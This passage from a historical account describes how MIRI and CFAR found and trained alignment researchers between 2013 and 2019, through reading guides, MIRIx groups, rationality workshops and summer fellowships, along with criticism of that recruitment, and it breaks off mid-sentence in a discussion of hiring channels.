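
Soares was also lucky with his timing, because in 2013 MIRI was short of researchers and held workshops often. A Less Wrong reader with a similar background found his story in 2018, when MIRI held far fewer workshops. The reader concluded that MIRI was "full" and decided to get a degree in mathematics.

### The research guide

In 2014 Soares told a reader that Helm's list was out of date and that he had little time to fix it. That November he replaced it with a guide, which MIRI promised to update regularly as new lines of research opened up.

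Soares chose the contents more strictly than Helm had. Helm, who worked before MIRI had turned to technical research, looked for subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant. Soares included only what people needed to understand MIRI's research at the time, and kept other useful mathematics in a separate section. He also added the research papers, roughly in the order a newcomer should read them. One reader who had tried to read MIRI's research and had not known where to start said this was very helpful.

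Soares starts *A Guide to MIRI's Research* with the basics. Set theory comes first because mathematicians state most of modern mathematics in its terms. Computability and logic establish what machines can and cannot do, and every later topic requires probability theory. He also asks readers to learn a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that if an agent's choices satisfy a few consistency rules, the agent acts as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and tried to get the highest value on average.

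Readers then choose one topic and study it in depth. The amount of reading varies a lot by topic. Corrigibility was so new that one or two papers were enough, though the problem was not easy, as MIRI's slow progress on it in 2015 showed. For logical uncertainty, Soares recommended four chapters of a second probability textbook, followed by five papers.

The optional tools, which were not necessary for understanding MIRI's research, include type theory, category theory and topology. Type theory can replace set theory as a foundation for mathematics, and it connects proofs with computer programs. Category theory describes structures so abstractly that a mathematician can recognise the same pattern in different fields and apply a method from one to another. Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, is often useful in unexpected places. When a reader recommended a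 more exciting book on type theory, Soares said it was a fine substitute but tended to send people "down the homotopy rabbit hole". He also told readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and to change topics if one didn't interest them.

#### From a logic textbook to an open problem

The readings on Vingean reflection show how a beginner could reach the limits of MIRI's knowledge. They start with first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "every number has a successor". MIRI used it for most of its simple models of self-modifying agents. At first Soares assigned the opening chapters of a textbook on model theory, but he admitted that the book was "rather brutal" and that an introduction to logic would be an easier way to learn the same material.

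An overview by Fallenstein and Soares comes next. Nobody had a good theory of how an agent with uncertain beliefs should reason about a smarter successor, so MIRI studied agents that rely on proofs.

The third reading, Yudkowsky's "The procrastination paradox", is about an agent that trusts its own reasoning too much, whereas the Löbian obstacle affects an agent that trusts its reasoning too little. In the example, a machine has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Its rule is to press the button today unless it can prove that it will press it later.

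1. The machine knows that it will follow the same rule tomorrow. So tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later still.
2. It trusts its future proofs. If it has such a proof tomorrow, it really will press the button later.
3. In both cases it will press the button after today. It has now proved this, so it does nothing today.
4. It reasons in the same way every day and never presses the button.

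The machine has proved something false, so its reasoning is unsound. A good theory of self-trust has to avoid this problem without bringing back the Löbian obstacle.

The student then reads the paper on truth and probability from MIRI's November 2012 experiment. The paper's system can reason about itself without contradiction, but Fallenstein later showed that it is unsound and falls into the procrastination paradox. The last main paper describes an agent with one part that suggests actions and another that checks them. In a simple setting, a sound agent of this kind can become highly confident in a successor much like itself.

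After that, the student could read technical reports on partial solutions, though Soares warned that most of them did not explain their motivation well. One report describes a partial solution that had become one of MIRI's favourites, the sequence of weaker and weaker theories that Fallenstein presented after the December 2013 workshop.

The student now had a precise question: can an agent trust its successors without letting them put a task off forever? In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar gave a partial answer, using a computer to check a proof that each reasoning system in an infinite chain can trust the next, as long as none can keep delegating the same task. According to Bourgon, MIRI's researchers disagreed about what else a real system would need, and about whether they could improve on this result before they had a full theory of logical uncertainty.

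### The missing AI textbook

The guide that Soares posted on Less Wrong in November 2014 included no AI textbook, and readers asked why. He answered that knowing what modern AI could do was nice but had little bearing on MIRI's open problems.

A programmer who was trying to build a general AI at home found this very hard to take seriously. Every real AI program simplifies the theory behind it to run on real hardware. The programmer argued that a theory of safety is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions, so researchers need to know what the simplifications are. The programmer was the kind of person MIRI worried about and had followed its work but considered it irrelevant, which "should be very concerning" to MIRI.

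Soares replied that MIRI was not yet trying to program a friendly AI. He compared its work to Claude Shannon's work on chess, as he did again in *MIRI's Approach*. Shannon had to understand computation, but not what the chess programs of the time could do. Soares expected that alignment researchers would eventually need detailed knowledge of practical AI, but only once they could say exactly what they wanted a system to do.

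The programmer then used an example from the first chapters of an AI textbook. If a program is looking for a six-step path with ten choices at each step, a search from one end may have to examine a million paths. Two searches of three steps each, one from the start and one from the goal, examine about 2,000 paths in total before they meet. The programmer thought MIRI should likewise work forwards from theory and backwards from systems that people could build. Soares answered that MIRI had no goal to search back from, because nobody had defined friendly behaviour precisely.

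Another reader pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, and would probably have found nothing useful if he had looked for a method of winning any game, including football and tag. The reader also imagined MIRI spending years on a theory based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem while practical AI researchers discovered that this was the wrong way to think about decisions. Soares saw about a 15% chance that the framework would prove inadequate.

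In the end Soares defended the narrower claim that people could understand MIRI's research without knowing much about modern AI. He agreed that other approaches would make more use of modern AI and said he would like MIRI to try several, but it had only three researchers. He soon added a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, near the end of the guide.

The narrower claim was probably correct, since the papers on the reading lists use logic and probability and very little machine learning. But people who had learned only enough to follow those papers would find it hard to judge whether the research would help with a real AI system. Soares had written the guide for people who were already giving MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and said it could not justify the choice of problems and was not meant to.

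### What changed by 2019

Machine learning was on Helm's list, disappeared in 2014 and later returned.

| Subject | Helm's list, 2013 | Guide, November 2014 | Guide by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory, logic, probability | Yes | Basics | Basics |
| AI textbook | Yes | Not at first, then near the end | Basics |
| Machine learning | Yes | No | Basics |
| Statistics | Bayesian methods | No separate textbook | Basics |
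| Functional programming, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Yes | No | No |
| Category theory | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Type theory and topology | No | Optional | Optional |

MIRI added the new textbooks on machine learning and statistics after it started its machine learning programme in 2016. It also replaced the discrete mathematics textbook with *Mathematics for Computer Science*, which a Less Wrong reader had suggested for the guide in a 2017 review.

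The research topics changed much less. The guide still stated that no formal theory of logical uncertainty existed, although MIRI had announced a method in 2016 that met many of its own requirements for one. In March 2019 MIRI added a note saying it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. MIRI now advised programmers to apply for engineering jobs and directed everyone else to "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction to agent foundations. People outside MIRI were still teaching much the same basics. RAISE's online *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, which began in 2018, consisted mostly of set theory, computability theory and logic.

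The 2019 note recommended Scott Garrabrant's "Fixed Point Exercises" to anyone who wanted problems to work on. People often asked Garrabrant what mathematics to study, and one of his answers was to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function *f* is a value *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, and fixed point theorems give conditions under which such a value must exist.

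Fixed point theorems are useful for studying agents that reason about themselves. Suppose a system must announce the probability *p* that it will take some action, and the announcement affects what it does. Let *f*(*p*) be the real probability of the action after the system announces *p*. The announcement is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* has no sudden jumps, an accurate announcement always exists, because *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1, so it must equal 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

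If a system acts whenever it has announced a probability below 1/2, and otherwise does not act, then *f* jumps from 1 to 0 and no announcement is accurate. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's, suggests letting the system choose at random when it announces exactly 1/2. If it then acts half the time, the announcement is accurate. The 2012 work on truth and probability relied on Kakutani's theorem, as did John Nash's proof that games have equilibria. Löb's theorem uses a different kind of fixed point, a sentence equivalent to a statement about its own provability.

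Garrabrant also said he had found the introductory course in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later courses much less so. His answer favours breadth, as Helm's list did, whereas Soares had told readers to choose one topic and study it in depth.

Soares's route through the textbooks was not typical of MIRI's staff. One researcher who joined in 2015 later admitted having read almost none of the books in the guide, and advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before spending two years studying mathematics in the hope of a job there. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* points out another risk of such a plan, which is that agent foundations has few uses elsewhere, while people who fail to get into safety research on machine learning can still use their skills in a well-paid industry job. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring fewer people, and it added another note to the guide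 that sent readers mainly to newer material and to contacts outside MIRI.

### Local groups

In the first version of the guide, Soares described what was perhaps the shortest path to a research job at MIRI. A candidate would study the readings, go to the nearest MIRIx group a few times, then attend one or two MIRI workshops and show an ability to contribute.

The idea for MIRIx came from outside the organisation. Garrabrant and a few others wanted to hold their own events modelled on MIRI's workshops, and at first called them something like "mini miri workshops". MIRI asked them to change the name because it suggested that MIRI was in charge, and proposed "MIRIx", after TEDx, the independently organised versions of the TED conference.

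In May 2014 MIRI offered to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organised such events (MIRI 2014). An event could be several days of work on a research problem, or just a few friends reading MIRI's papers, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner. MIRI sometimes offered to have a researcher teach at the first meeting, in person or over Skype. It wanted more people to think about AI safety, and hoped to find some it could invite to its own workshops or hire.

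By early 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. Some of them already knew the subject well, including Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who took part in a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda for AI safety that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted.

MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to Bourgon. If the number of groups stayed at 14, they averaged fewer than three funded events each. Those events alone would not have given a beginner much practice, though groups could also meet without funding.

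The groups were more useful for finding people who could already do research. MIRI invited promising members to its 2015 summer workshops and began paying the most productive ones to work on its problems remotely and part-time. It also hired one participant, James Cook, on contract to help expand the programme. Later that year, MIRI turned the mostly unpaid post of research associate into a paid one for people based at other institutions. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who had brought his work to the July 2013 workshop, both held one of these posts before joining the staff. MIRI could now see what people produced over several months without asking them to leave their university or move to Berkeley. MIRI ended the MIRIx programme in 2024.

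### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

In 2015 MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for discussing alignment research. Soares then rewrote his advice to describe two usual paths into MIRI. One was to attend a workshop and get to know the staff, though he warned that places were limited and gaps between workshops could be long. The other was to make progress on the research independently and tell MIRI about it. He thought the fastest way to start was to read the forum, find an open problem that people were working on, solve it and post a link to the result.

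Self-study guides, local groups and the research forum were open to people who could not travel. They also gave outsiders a better chance of reaching MIRI's researchers than they had in 2013.

Soares admitted that the forum was difficult for newcomers to follow. It was mainly for researchers who already understood each other to discuss rough, partial results, and he intended the guide to prepare people to read it. Candidates had to work out from other people's unfinished notes what the question was and why it mattered, which made the forum a more realistic test of research ability than a textbook but a poor place to learn.

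MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts on the research forum in 2015, or between two and three a week. This count measures the existing group's output, so it doesn't show how many outsiders made contact after solving a problem. Some collaborators used the forum in place of formal publication. Bourgon described research associate Vanessa Kosoy's work on "optimal estimators" as a large separate body of research on logical uncertainty. At the time of his review, much of this work was on the forum, but Kosoy had not formally published any of it.

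By 2019 MIRI had moved its public discussions to Less Wrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum warned new visitors that it accepted very few members and suggested that they post on Less Wrong instead. One reader complained that for someone hoping to join MIRI, this was no easier than travelling to a workshop.

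## Rationality workshops, summer fellows and maths camps

MIRI expected its recruits to learn most of their mathematics alone, but it also wanted them trained in rationality, CFAR's speciality. MIRI provided CFAR's original funding and the two shared an office, according to Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016), a blog extract from a magazine article.

Researchers get little warning of mistakes when nobody has made their question precise, so the habit of checking their own thinking matters more than in ordinary mathematics. Training might also help people who could already do the research but had not decided to do it.

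A member of CFAR's senior staff described a closer link in *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*. Both organisations wanted to know what rationality is and how it works in practice. CFAR investigated this by watching people, and MIRI by studying mathematical models of agents. A few MIRI researchers joined CFAR for a workshop in November 2017. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, noticed that several CFAR techniques addressed a problem similar to one on MIRI's agenda: how far to constrain an agent that knows more than you do. People face a version of this problem when they decide whether to keep a promise to themselves, because they usually know more by then than when they made it. CFAR used ideas from the meeting in its next advanced workshop, but the staff member had little sense of how much MIRI had gained from it.

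### The CFAR workshop

CFAR's standard workshop lasted four days, and a reader of the retrospective gave the price as $4,000. CFAR did not usually advertise, and people tended to hear about it from colleagues, often at technology companies, or through Less Wrong. CFAR had 167 new alumni in 2016 and 275 in 2017.

The instructors taught techniques for thinking and acting. With trigger-action plans, people decide in advance to take a particular action when a particular event happens. In "double crux", two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Soares thought double crux had helped MIRI's researchers work together. The instructors also taught a rule that anyone who notices an important problem should spend five minutes by the clock trying to solve it.

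Goal factoring had the most direct effect on recruitment. It is a way of examining an action that someone feels drawn to or reluctant to take. For example, a doctoral student might use it when they have an offer of a research job abroad but feel unable to accept it.

1. The student writes down everything that staying at the university provides, including reasons that are embarrassing to admit. The list might be a degree, friends nearby and something to fall back on.
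2. For each item, the student looks for another way to get it. A leave of absence might keep the degree open, regular visits might keep the friends, and a trial period might make the job less of a gamble.
3. The student imagines having arranged all this and checks whether the reluctance has gone. If it hasn't, something is missing from the list, and the student goes back to the first step.
4. If some items have no substitute, the student has learned what the job would really cost and can decide whether it is worth it.

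In a set of case studies, CFAR (2017) reported that MIRI had discussed hiring Benja Fallenstein full-time, but that the idea felt untenable to her for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a member of staff, using goal factoring among other techniques. She worked out why leaving her doctoral programme felt so bad, saw that the problems were fixable, and made plans to join MIRI. Soares believed that without Fallenstein he would have taken at least a couple more years to get involved. If both accounts are right, that conversation helped MIRI make its first two research hires after its change of direction.

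Goal factoring can just as easily show people that they want to stay where they are. But the person helping Fallenstein think worked for an organisation with close ties to MIRI.

### Effects after a year

CFAR tried to find out whether its workshops changed people. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared the answers 135 participants gave shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant to about the 62nd percentile of the group's pre-workshop scores.

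| Measure | Result after about a year | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | Higher | 0.36 |
| Finding a technique that helps | Every 59 days instead of every 98 | 0.34 |
| Feeling that one's life is stuck | Less | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | 0.24 |
| Happiness | Higher | 0.19 |
| Belief that one can solve problems | Higher | 0.16 |
| Openness to ideas | No significant change | 0.06 |
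| Correct answers to a reasoning puzzle | 43% instead of 34%, not significant | 0.19 |

In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. To avoid practice effects, Keys gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and the other half afterwards, which left groups too small to detect a modest improvement. He also tested for three well-known biases, but could not detect these even in the people who had not yet attended.

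The gains were small and almost all self-reported. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 61 did not complete the second. There was no control group, so some participants might have improved anyway, especially if they had signed up at a low point. Keys reported that a small randomised trial CFAR ran in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems. But CFAR had not published the full results, and one member of the trial's control group said this made the new data harder to trust.

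None of these tests measured mathematical or research ability. In 2012 CFAR had also interviewed people about intellectual topics and rated how clearly they reasoned, which was closer to what MIRI wanted, but it dropped the interviews because the ratings were unreliable. Whether such training works is still open to doubt. In *Extreme Rationality Still Not That Great* (2026), a Less Wrong contributor looked back at applied rationality and saw few successes.

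### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

In July 2015 CFAR and MIRI combined the two kinds of training in the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which lasted three weeks. CFAR ran it and MIRI paid for it. Applicants filled in a two-minute form and then had an interview. Places were free, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. CFAR looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal requirements, because it wanted people with different strengths to teach each other. CFAR would run the program only if it found at least 14 good participants, which it did.

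Less Wrong readers complained that CFAR had advertised the programme too late. Most people had already made their summer plans, and one reader suspected that the best candidates were the most likely to have done so. CFAR admitted the programme was a last-minute idea and said it had considered waiting a year, but it was pleased with the number and quality of applications. It also said it could not have planned such a programme a year earlier. AI risk had since become more respectable, so more mathematicians were interested, and CFAR could work openly for MIRI with less risk of putting off its wider audience.

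The table gives what CFAR and MIRI recorded about each run.

| Year | Dates | Organisers | Participants | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Three weeks in July | CFAR, for MIRI | At least 14 | Changes of career plan |
| 2016 | No dates given | CFAR, for MIRI | No figure given | None given |
| 2017 | September | CFAR | No figure given | None given |
| 2018 | 27 June to 14 July | CFAR and MIRI | About 20 to 24 | 28 posts from one day of writing |
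| 2019 | 9 to 24 August | CFAR and MIRI | No figure given | Posts from one day of writing |

CFAR ran the programme in 2017 as the AI Summer Fellows Program, although MIRI did not need it that year. CFAR wanted to get better at helping people work on AI risk, and it also found that working with mathematicians and programmers gave it ideas. At the end of the year it was still collecting data on the results.

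According to *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, the 2018 programme was again free and lasted 18 days. Another announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, promised participants practice in technical research with MIRI's staff. People from other groups also came, including Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), who discussed alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and with people early in their careers (CHAI, 2018).

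#### The design by 2019

From the start, CFAR had wanted to take participants as far as possible in four skills. By 2019 it and MIRI described them in this way:

- Reasoning with a human brain: understanding how one's own mind works well enough to allow for its biases and blind spots.
- Epistemic rationality, or forming accurate beliefs: noticing where the steps of an argument do not connect, and asking why anyone believes a particular forecast about AI.
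- Knowledge of the field: following the main disagreements among its leaders, and seeing why an open question looks urgent under some assumptions and not others.
- Research: finding a good question, making progress on it with other people, and explaining the result.

MIRI had complained for years that it couldn't find people who knew which questions to ask, and it now tried to teach this skill. Participants spent several days of the programme researching open questions alongside its staff. They lived at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and had to keep the fortnight free of other appointments and deadlines. CFAR had also solved its problem with short notice by closing applications on 31 March, more than four months before the start.

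The writing days are the best record of what participants could do. On 10 July 2018 everyone at the programme spent the day writing up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts, including one by Joar Skalse about how two agents with the same source code can pursue different goals. The programme held another writing day on 22 August 2019. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, also by Pace, lists at least four posts by John Wentworth and one by Scott Garrabrant, who was already on MIRI's staff.

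MIRI considered the 2019 programme very successful, and its *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted six posts by four people. One of Wentworth's posts connected markets with logical induction, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo's two posts were about strategy, such as whether one group could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. MIRI could see from the posts who could turn an idea into a readable argument in a day, but not how much participants had learned from the programme, because they were writing about ideas they already had.

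### SPARC and other ways to reach young mathematicians

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) admitted school students, and CFAR helped run it every year from 2012. Some classes were mathematical and others were closer to CFAR's workshops. A European version with slightly more of CFAR's material began in Oxford in 2016, then moved to London under the name ESPR.

MIRI co-sponsored the SPARC maths camp in 2014 and sponsored it again in 2015. The students learned about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and met people from MIRI's social circle. They were taught nothing about MIRI's research, which was reasonable restraint with teenagers, but MIRI still counted the camp among its efforts to attract researchers. By early 2015 at least one former student had shown serious interest in working at MIRI, though most were too early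 in their studies for MIRI to consider. CFAR did not measure SPARC's effect on students' careers in its later impact report.

Muehlhauser had hoped in 2012 to sponsor the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar events. MIRI's review of 2014 mentions no such sponsorship, so SPARC, which relied on contest results, was probably MIRI's main way of meeting olympiad students. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel reached far more people, and MIRI called it a "surprisingly effective outreach tool" in the same review. He finished the novel in early 2015, and MIRI published his essays as an e-book that March.

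The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists a recommended grant of $111,757 for Anna Salamon of CFAR, to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers, and another of $88,050 for SPARC, with Jacob Steinhardt as the lead applicant. Steinhardt had doubted that mathematicians were the best people for alignment research, but evidently thought a camp for them worthwhile. The two grants came to just under $200,000, in a round of about $7 million that went mostly to research. In September 2016, CFAR ran a programme for machine learning researchers, hoping they would think more carefully about the effects of AI, but found it hard to tell whether this had worked.

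### CFAR's change of focus

Until late 2016 CFAR described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning that it taught people to think and let them decide what to work on. Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December, in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, that CFAR would now concentrate on people trying to prevent human extinction, especially through AI safety. She argued that these efforts suffered less from a shortage of supporters than from weaknesses in how people thought, alone and together. CFAR would look for AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who wanted to study thinking itself.

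Many people who replied to *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* liked CFAR but were uneasy about the change. One had greatly enjoyed a workshop that May, and had gone partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI. This person was very sceptical of MIRI's work and did not want friends to associate them with it. Such people gave MIRI a reason to keep the two organisations separate, since a sceptic who would never attend a MIRI event might still attend one of CFAR's.

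Another reader agreed that AI safety was important and that good thinking mattered to it, and for that reason worried that participants would feel pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of working it out for themselves. The reader would have preferred a new organisation for AI, just as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. A donor who planned to stop giving argued similarly that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI risk first, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the reasoning techniques that supported that priority.

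A third objection was that CFAR trained people to judge ideas but not to come up with them. The reader who raised it thought that coming up with ideas is a skill people can practise, though most early attempts will be bad. Someone else suggested studying Paul Christiano, who was good at coming up with ideas.

CFAR replied that it would keep its general workshops, partly because it valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it needed the money. It was also happy to help others run their own. A defender said little had changed, because CFAR had always hoped to produce people who could solve the world's most important problems.

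CFAR had trouble explaining its mission. One reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* thought it had so much jargon that it might put off the people CFAR wanted to attract. Two weeks after the announcement, in the discussion of Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), Salamon described the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but said she had not yet worked out how to explain it clearly.

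In the discussion of the 2017 retrospective, Salamon said that CFAR did most of its good through free programmes, because it could choose participants for their likely effect on AI. Donations determined how many of these programmes it could run, she said. CFAR planned fewer paid workshops for 2018. One reader was surprised that CFAR would turn away people willing to pay $4,000, and thought that teaching large numbers of people would do more good in the long run. Another reader replied that a business selling workshops would end up looking for rich customers instead of promising ones.

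### What CFAR changed, and whom it selected

In an impact report the following year, CFAR (2017) counted the alumni it had helped to do more good. To qualify, a person had to be on a path that CFAR considered high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 (18%) qualified. Fifteen of them had worked at or collaborated with MIRI, and another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job in the field.

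CFAR then scored the size of each person's change. By this measure, its special AI programmes, which included MSFP, achieved about 3.3 times as much per participant as ordinary workshops. This is the average of two estimates, 3.7 when CFAR gave full credit to every programme a person had attended and 2.9 when it credited only the first.

The ratio exaggerates the effect of the teaching. People who came to the AI programmes were already interested in AI safety, and CFAR had selected them for that interest. CFAR looked closely at 22 of its most successful alumni. All 12 who worked on AI safety had known about the subject before they came, and for eight it had already been a major focus. CFAR had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. It acknowledged that about half its alumni had not answered the survey, and that it could have missed people who would have done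 something more valuable without CFAR.

There is better evidence that CFAR affected the timing of decisions. Several of MIRI's researchers estimated what would have happened without it.

| Researcher | CFAR event | Own account of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop, 2012 | Raised the chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to 60% |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop, January 2015 | Would probably have joined later, with a 10% to 50% chance of never joining |
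| Scott Garrabrant | MSFP, 2015 | Would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken an academic post |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MSFP, 2015 | Stopped waiting for more qualifications before doing research |

Garrabrant finished his doctorate in five months instead of a year so that he could start sooner. But he had already run MIRIx workshops and attended one of MIRI's own, so the summer programme came near the end of a long recruitment process. Soares thought that what staff had learned through CFAR accounted for 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output. These figures are guesses by people who appeared in CFAR's case studies and thought well of it.

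### Shared beliefs and social pressure

CFAR's figures also support a common criticism of recruiting through the rationalist community, the network around Less Wrong, MIRI and CFAR. Among alumni already involved in that community or in effective altruism, 32% met CFAR's standard for increased impact, compared with 14% of the rest. Of those who met it, 29% had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR. People who already shared the community's views, or were willing to move to join it, were more likely to count as successes. CFAR pointed out that enthusiasm might explain both the move and the later work.

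People at ordinary workshops did not always know that they might be candidates. A former CFAR employee later said that most of its effort between 2015 and 2018 had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, but that staff at its regular programmes looked out for promising people who might want to get involved. When someone else guessed in a 2021 comment that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, a person replying from CFAR's side agreed that this had been true for several years but said it no longer was.

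#### Taylor's account

The most detailed criticism came from Jessica Taylor, one of CFAR's own success stories. In the 2017 case studies, she estimated that CFAR had made her 15% to 20% more productive. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) gives a much darker account of the same period. Taylor had turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, because the problem seemed more important and the people were thoughtful and ambitious. She enjoyed the research, at least for a time, and thought some of it was the best she had done.

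As MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, Taylor felt growing pressure to agree. She disagreed about when it would arrive and how secret research needed to be, and people tried hard to change her mind. Someone in the community told her that doubting the short forecasts meant she thought she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. She noted that Yudkowsky himself would reject this argument. People also discouraged her from publishing her own forecast, saying that discussing the subject might bring dangerous AI closer. She thought MIRI probably would not have hired her if she had been the kind of person to trust her own judgement over an organisation's.

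She also said that many people in the community believed they were among the very few who could solve alignment. Taylor came to feel that it was uniquely her job. Most of her social life was in the community, where people spent a lot of time "debugging" each other, or helping each other find and fix psychological problems. Salamon did much of this, and Taylor thought it gave senior people power over junior ones. She grew distant from old friends and family, who did not understand the work. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent time in hospital. She knew of other serious mental health crises in the same social circle, but said they were hard to attribute to MIRI or CFAR because not everyone involved had worked there.

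#### The replies

Taylor added several corrections from staff to her post. Salamon said that some people did hope to transform themselves, but that others usually accepted those who didn't. Taylor had written that MIRI's plan for averting disaster might let a small group take over the world. Soares replied that the group did not have to be MIRI, and that the plan was only an example.

A psychiatrist who knew the community disputed her explanation of the crises. He argued that most of the people affected belonged to a group that was hostile to MIRI and CFAR, recruited from their social network, and encouraged drug use and paranoia. He said he had no hard evidence for all of this. He also thought MIRI had been right not to treat her ideas at the time as reasonable.

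Someone who worked for CFAR from 2016 to 2020 responded to harsher claims by an anonymous commenter in the same discussion. The employee said that CFAR never had more than about 11 staff and had little fixed hierarchy. The employee reported asking for most of their own debugging conversations and said these were easy to refuse. The employee also said that Salamon had spoken strongly against psychedelics and that staff were not supposed to discuss them with participants.

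The employee did concede that early on they had been too ready to defer to Salamon, and might make big changes of direction at her suggestion without really understanding why. The employee wrote that both of them would now call this a mistake, but that it had done no great harm and that young people often defer to those they admire. MIRI had wanted young recruits partly because they were open to radical ideas, but that openness also made it harder for them to judge whether they had been persuaded or had simply gone along.

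Despite her criticisms, Taylor thought most of CFAR's techniques were good and that she had learned a lot from studying her own mind. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, since she had no reason to think either would have been better for her.

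## Who was hired and how their research was judged

Taylor was one of at least 17 people who joined MIRI's research staff between 2014 and 2018. The table leaves out interns, forecasting researchers and collaborators who stayed at other institutions. Its information on departures comes partly from MIRI's staff page, *Our Team*, as of late 2024.

| Researcher | Background | Route to MIRI | Joined | Left, where known |
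|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematics degree, Vienna | Workshops from April 2013 | April 2014 | Still listed in 2024 |
| Nate Soares | Computer science degree; Google | Course list; workshop, December 2013; research associate | April 2014 | President in 2024 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Mathematics doctorate; Quixey, a search startup | CFAR workshop, 2012; workshops from 2013 | March 2015 | 2017 |
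| Jessica Taylor | Machine learning | Workshop, 2013; CFAR workshop, 2015 | August 2015 | 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematics doctorate, Berkeley; CFAR co-founder | Workshops from 2013 | September 2015 | At UC Berkeley by November 2017 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics doctorate, UCLA | MIRIx; workshop, May 2015; summer fellow; research associate | December 2015 | Still listed in 2024 |
| Ryan Carey | Data scientist | Collaboration on machine learning research | September 2016, for a fixed term | |
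| Marcello Herreshoff | Mathematics degree, Stanford; Google | Workshops from November 2012 | April 2017 | |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, Waterloo; Google | Workshops from May 2015 | April 2017 | Still listed in 2024 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Mathematics degree, Chicago; doctoral student in logic, Berkeley | Summer fellow, 2015; research associate | June 2017 | Still listed in 2024 |
| Abram Demski | Doctoral student in computer science, USC | Workshops from 2013; research associate; summer fellow | By July 2017 | Still listed in 2024 |
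| Jesse Liptrap | Mathematics doctorate, UC Santa Barbara; Google | Engineering recruitment | 2017 | |
| Nick Tarleton | Computer science and decision science, Carnegie Mellon; Quixey | Summer fellow, 2015 | 2017 | |
| Buck Shlegeris | Computer science, Australian National University; PayPal | | 2018 | |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | Computer engineering, Virginia Tech; Cruise Automation | Workshop for engineers, run with CFAR | 2018 | |
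| Edward Kmett | Prominent programmer in the functional language Haskell | | 2018 | |
| James Payor | Mathematics and computer science, MIT; software startup | | 2018 | |

The staff page is an imperfect guide to who still worked at MIRI. It described Demski as a doctoral student, and MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024.

Eight of the 17 had trained as mathematicians, including seven of the first 11. The last six all came from software jobs and were hired after MIRI had started looking for engineers. Muehlhauser had wanted people at the level of an olympiad medallist, and MIRI mentioned contest results when it announced two of the hires. MIRI (2017) noted that Herreshoff had received two honourable mentions in the Putnam. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that Payor had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest.

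The research workshops were by far the most important channel. Ten of the first 11 hires had attended at least one before they joined, and the exception, Carey, was already working with MIRI on machine learning. Sorting all 17 by the first MIRI event they attended gives this count:

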